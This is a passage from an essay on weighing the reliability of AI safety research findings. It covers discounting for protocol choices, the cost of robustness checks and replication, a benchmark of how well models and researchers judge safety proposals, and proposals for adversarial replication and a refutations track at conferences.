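The flat penalty ranks the papers in the wrong order. Paper A's lead under the other rule depends little on the invented numbers. Its twelve values of f would each have to rise from 1% to 5.7% for the papers to tie, which would mean the reader had learned almost nothing from the alternatives tried. The lead also depends little on whether the choices are independent. However they are related, the chance that all of them hold is at least 1 minus the sum of the fs and at most 1 minus the largest f. That chance is between 88% and 99% for Paper A and between 38% and 75% for Paper B.

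Selection lowers C₀. If Paper B gives no reason for using layer 14, and the reader suspects the equivalent of three independent tries, C₀ drops to 71% and the final figure to 35%. A reader who only wants to know whether the effect exists in the original setup can ignore the fs and use C₀ alone. This is Nanda's distinction between misleading and fiddly results, with C₀ covering the risk of a fluke and the fs covering fiddliness.

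The rule does not account for interactions between choices. Paper A changed one choice at a time, which takes about a dozen extra runs, while testing every combination of two options per choice would take 4,096. A layer and a strength that each look safe when varied alone could still fail together. Where that is likely, a higher f is appropriate for the pair unless the team varied them jointly.

The rule also doesn't test whether a paper interprets its result correctly. A paper could vary every choice, score 85% under the rule, and still describe its result as introspection when a more mundane process would produce the same numbers. The reader has to ask separately which other explanations the experiment could have ruled out. Nobody has tested the rule against actual replications, and none of SCORE's automated systems for predicting replication was consistently effective, so it would be unwise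 to treat the rule's output as a calibrated probability. The rule is better suited to deciding which of two papers to trust more, and which choice to check first.

### What checking costs

Discounting takes a few minutes but produces no new evidence. The table shows what three kinds of check could add for Paper B, assuming 400 answers per comparison and a cost of one cent to generate and judge each answer. The assumed labour is one hour for the seeds, eight hours for the multiverse analysis and four working weeks for the replication, at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

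| Check | Work involved | Rough cost | Confidence if Paper B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount only | Reading the paper | Almost nothing | 43% |
| Five more seeds | 2,000 answers | $170 | 46% |
| Small multiverse analysis | 16 pipelines, 6,400 answers | $1,300 | 84% |
| Independent replication | New questions, own pipeline | $24,000 or more | 92% |

Rerunning seeds takes little effort, but it does little to test this paper's result because the seed was never the main worry. The multiverse analysis tries two options for each of the four choices in every combination. If all 16 pipelines agree, each f falls to about 1%. If they disagree, we can usually tell from the pattern which choice is fragile. Passing would put Paper B slightly above Paper A because Paper B would have fewer choices left to go wrong, so the number of choices does matter to that extent.

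The multiverse analysis cannot raise confidence above C₀, because it reuses the same questions and any luck in them affects its results too. An independent replication can, and with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a success would raise the reader's confidence from 43% to 92%, while a failure would lower it to 14%. Replication costs nearly twenty times as much as the multiverse analysis, so it makes sense to run the multiverse analysis first and save replication for findings that people intend to rely on.

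When each pipeline requires training a model, sixteen full reruns at $8,900 each would cost about $142,000. A team testing a tamper-resistant safeguard will therefore often be able to vary only two or three choices, and readers will have to discount the result for the choices it didn't vary. AI agents could reduce the labour cost, since Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run. But in the ICML challenge, agents made enough mistakes in designing tests that somebody would have to check their work.

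### How well people and models judge research

A formal discount would be unnecessary if experienced readers could recognise weak research. The best recent evidence on this in AI safety concerns proposals rather than finished results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and tested whether AI models could pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

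To produce the labels, ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed with researchers outside their pair about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that a researcher called strongly confident after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept the strongly confident judgements where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, and estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the resulting labels. A second measure of agreement gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs of proposals.

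The 77% is therefore the researchers' figure for the clearest cases. On ordinary pairs they hardly agreed, though they had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time. On 92 pairs, that is about 1.9 standard errors above guessing. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the top score would still have been nearly 60% on average, so this score alone is weak evidence of skill. Two other findings suggest that Fable 5 has some skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both scores come from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues found that on such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question,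 which the researchers had been told not to focus on.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the scores are weak evidence of which model has better taste.

These results don't measure whether anyone can predict which findings will replicate, because the labels record preferences about proposals that nobody carried out. The forecasters in SCORE, who had completed studies to read, predicted replication much better than chance. Still, the low agreement in TASTE is a reason to be wary of relying on one reviewer's impression. Two people could estimate the fs in the discount separately, discuss their differences, and give more weight to the estimates they both feel sure about.

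### Hostile replication and refutations

Some researchers want institutions to check safety claims, so that readers have less to guess. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code under which any major safety claim needs at least one independent replication by people trying to break it. The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work only has to label its conjectures, declare conflicts of interest and list its uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs an outside replication or adversarial test, and a claim used to justify releasing a model has to meet the whole code.

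Scaling the duties in this way is sensible because it would have required little of Lindsey's exploratory experiments and a lot of TAR and the jailbreak defences, where a wrong conclusion could do the most harm. The code would also require authors to disclose any access that outsiders lack, such as the ability to edit a closed model's activations.

The evidence that the field needs the code is weaker. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside adversarial test of its main claim. The 95% confidence interval runs up to 28%, and one person classified all the papers. The figure would also be low in any case, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. A separate audit scored eight influential papers on the code's principles, and Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group.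 But the four groups averaged 0, 0.75, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, so some of the papers at least partly met the standard.

The obvious objection to hostile replication is that it takes money and time. A laboratory that accepts it while its competitors don't will be slower to publish and release, as Navaie recognises. One proposed remedy is for funders to reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for adversarial verification. A $10 million programme could then pay for about 20 to 40 replications of simple experiments like Paper B's, at $24,000 each, but far fewer replications that involve training large models.

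Navaie would use a lottery to choose some of the claims to verify, mainly to stop laboratories from gaming the rules. If each claim had a 10% chance of selection, a laboratory making ten claims would have a 65% chance of having at least one checked. The greater benefit of a lottery may be an estimate of how often claims fail, which the five cases cannot provide. Fifty randomly chosen claims would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 14 percentage points.

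*Position* proposes instead that machine learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Peer reviewers have only a few weeks, and finding a deep flaw usually takes longer. Large conferences also have no standard way to attach a correction to a published paper, so critiques end up on social media or in venues that few people read. One critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has received 2% as many citations as the original.

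The track would accept more than failed reproductions. *Position* points out that a result can be correct and reproducible but its interpretation misleading, as happened with several of the probing and introspection results. Requiring authors only to share working code would not catch these cases. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and aimed at a central claim, and the original authors could respond.

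That right of reply matters because refutations also depend on protocol choices. *Position* describes a refutation that reported a defence against adversarial examples was not robust, but whose authors later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A reply can also reveal faults that the critics missed, as happened in Qi and colleagues' exchange with the developers of TAR.

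However, a track for refutations would be a poor source of failure rates. It would favour mind-changing critiques of influential papers, and a team that tried to refute a finding but ended up confirming it would have less to submit. The two proposals would therefore work best together. The lottery would measure how often claims fail, and papers in the track would explain why particular claims did. Navaie also suggests comparing matched papers that do and don't follow the code's practices, to see which replicate more often. The same comparison could test whether untested fragile choices predict failure better than the total number of choices does.
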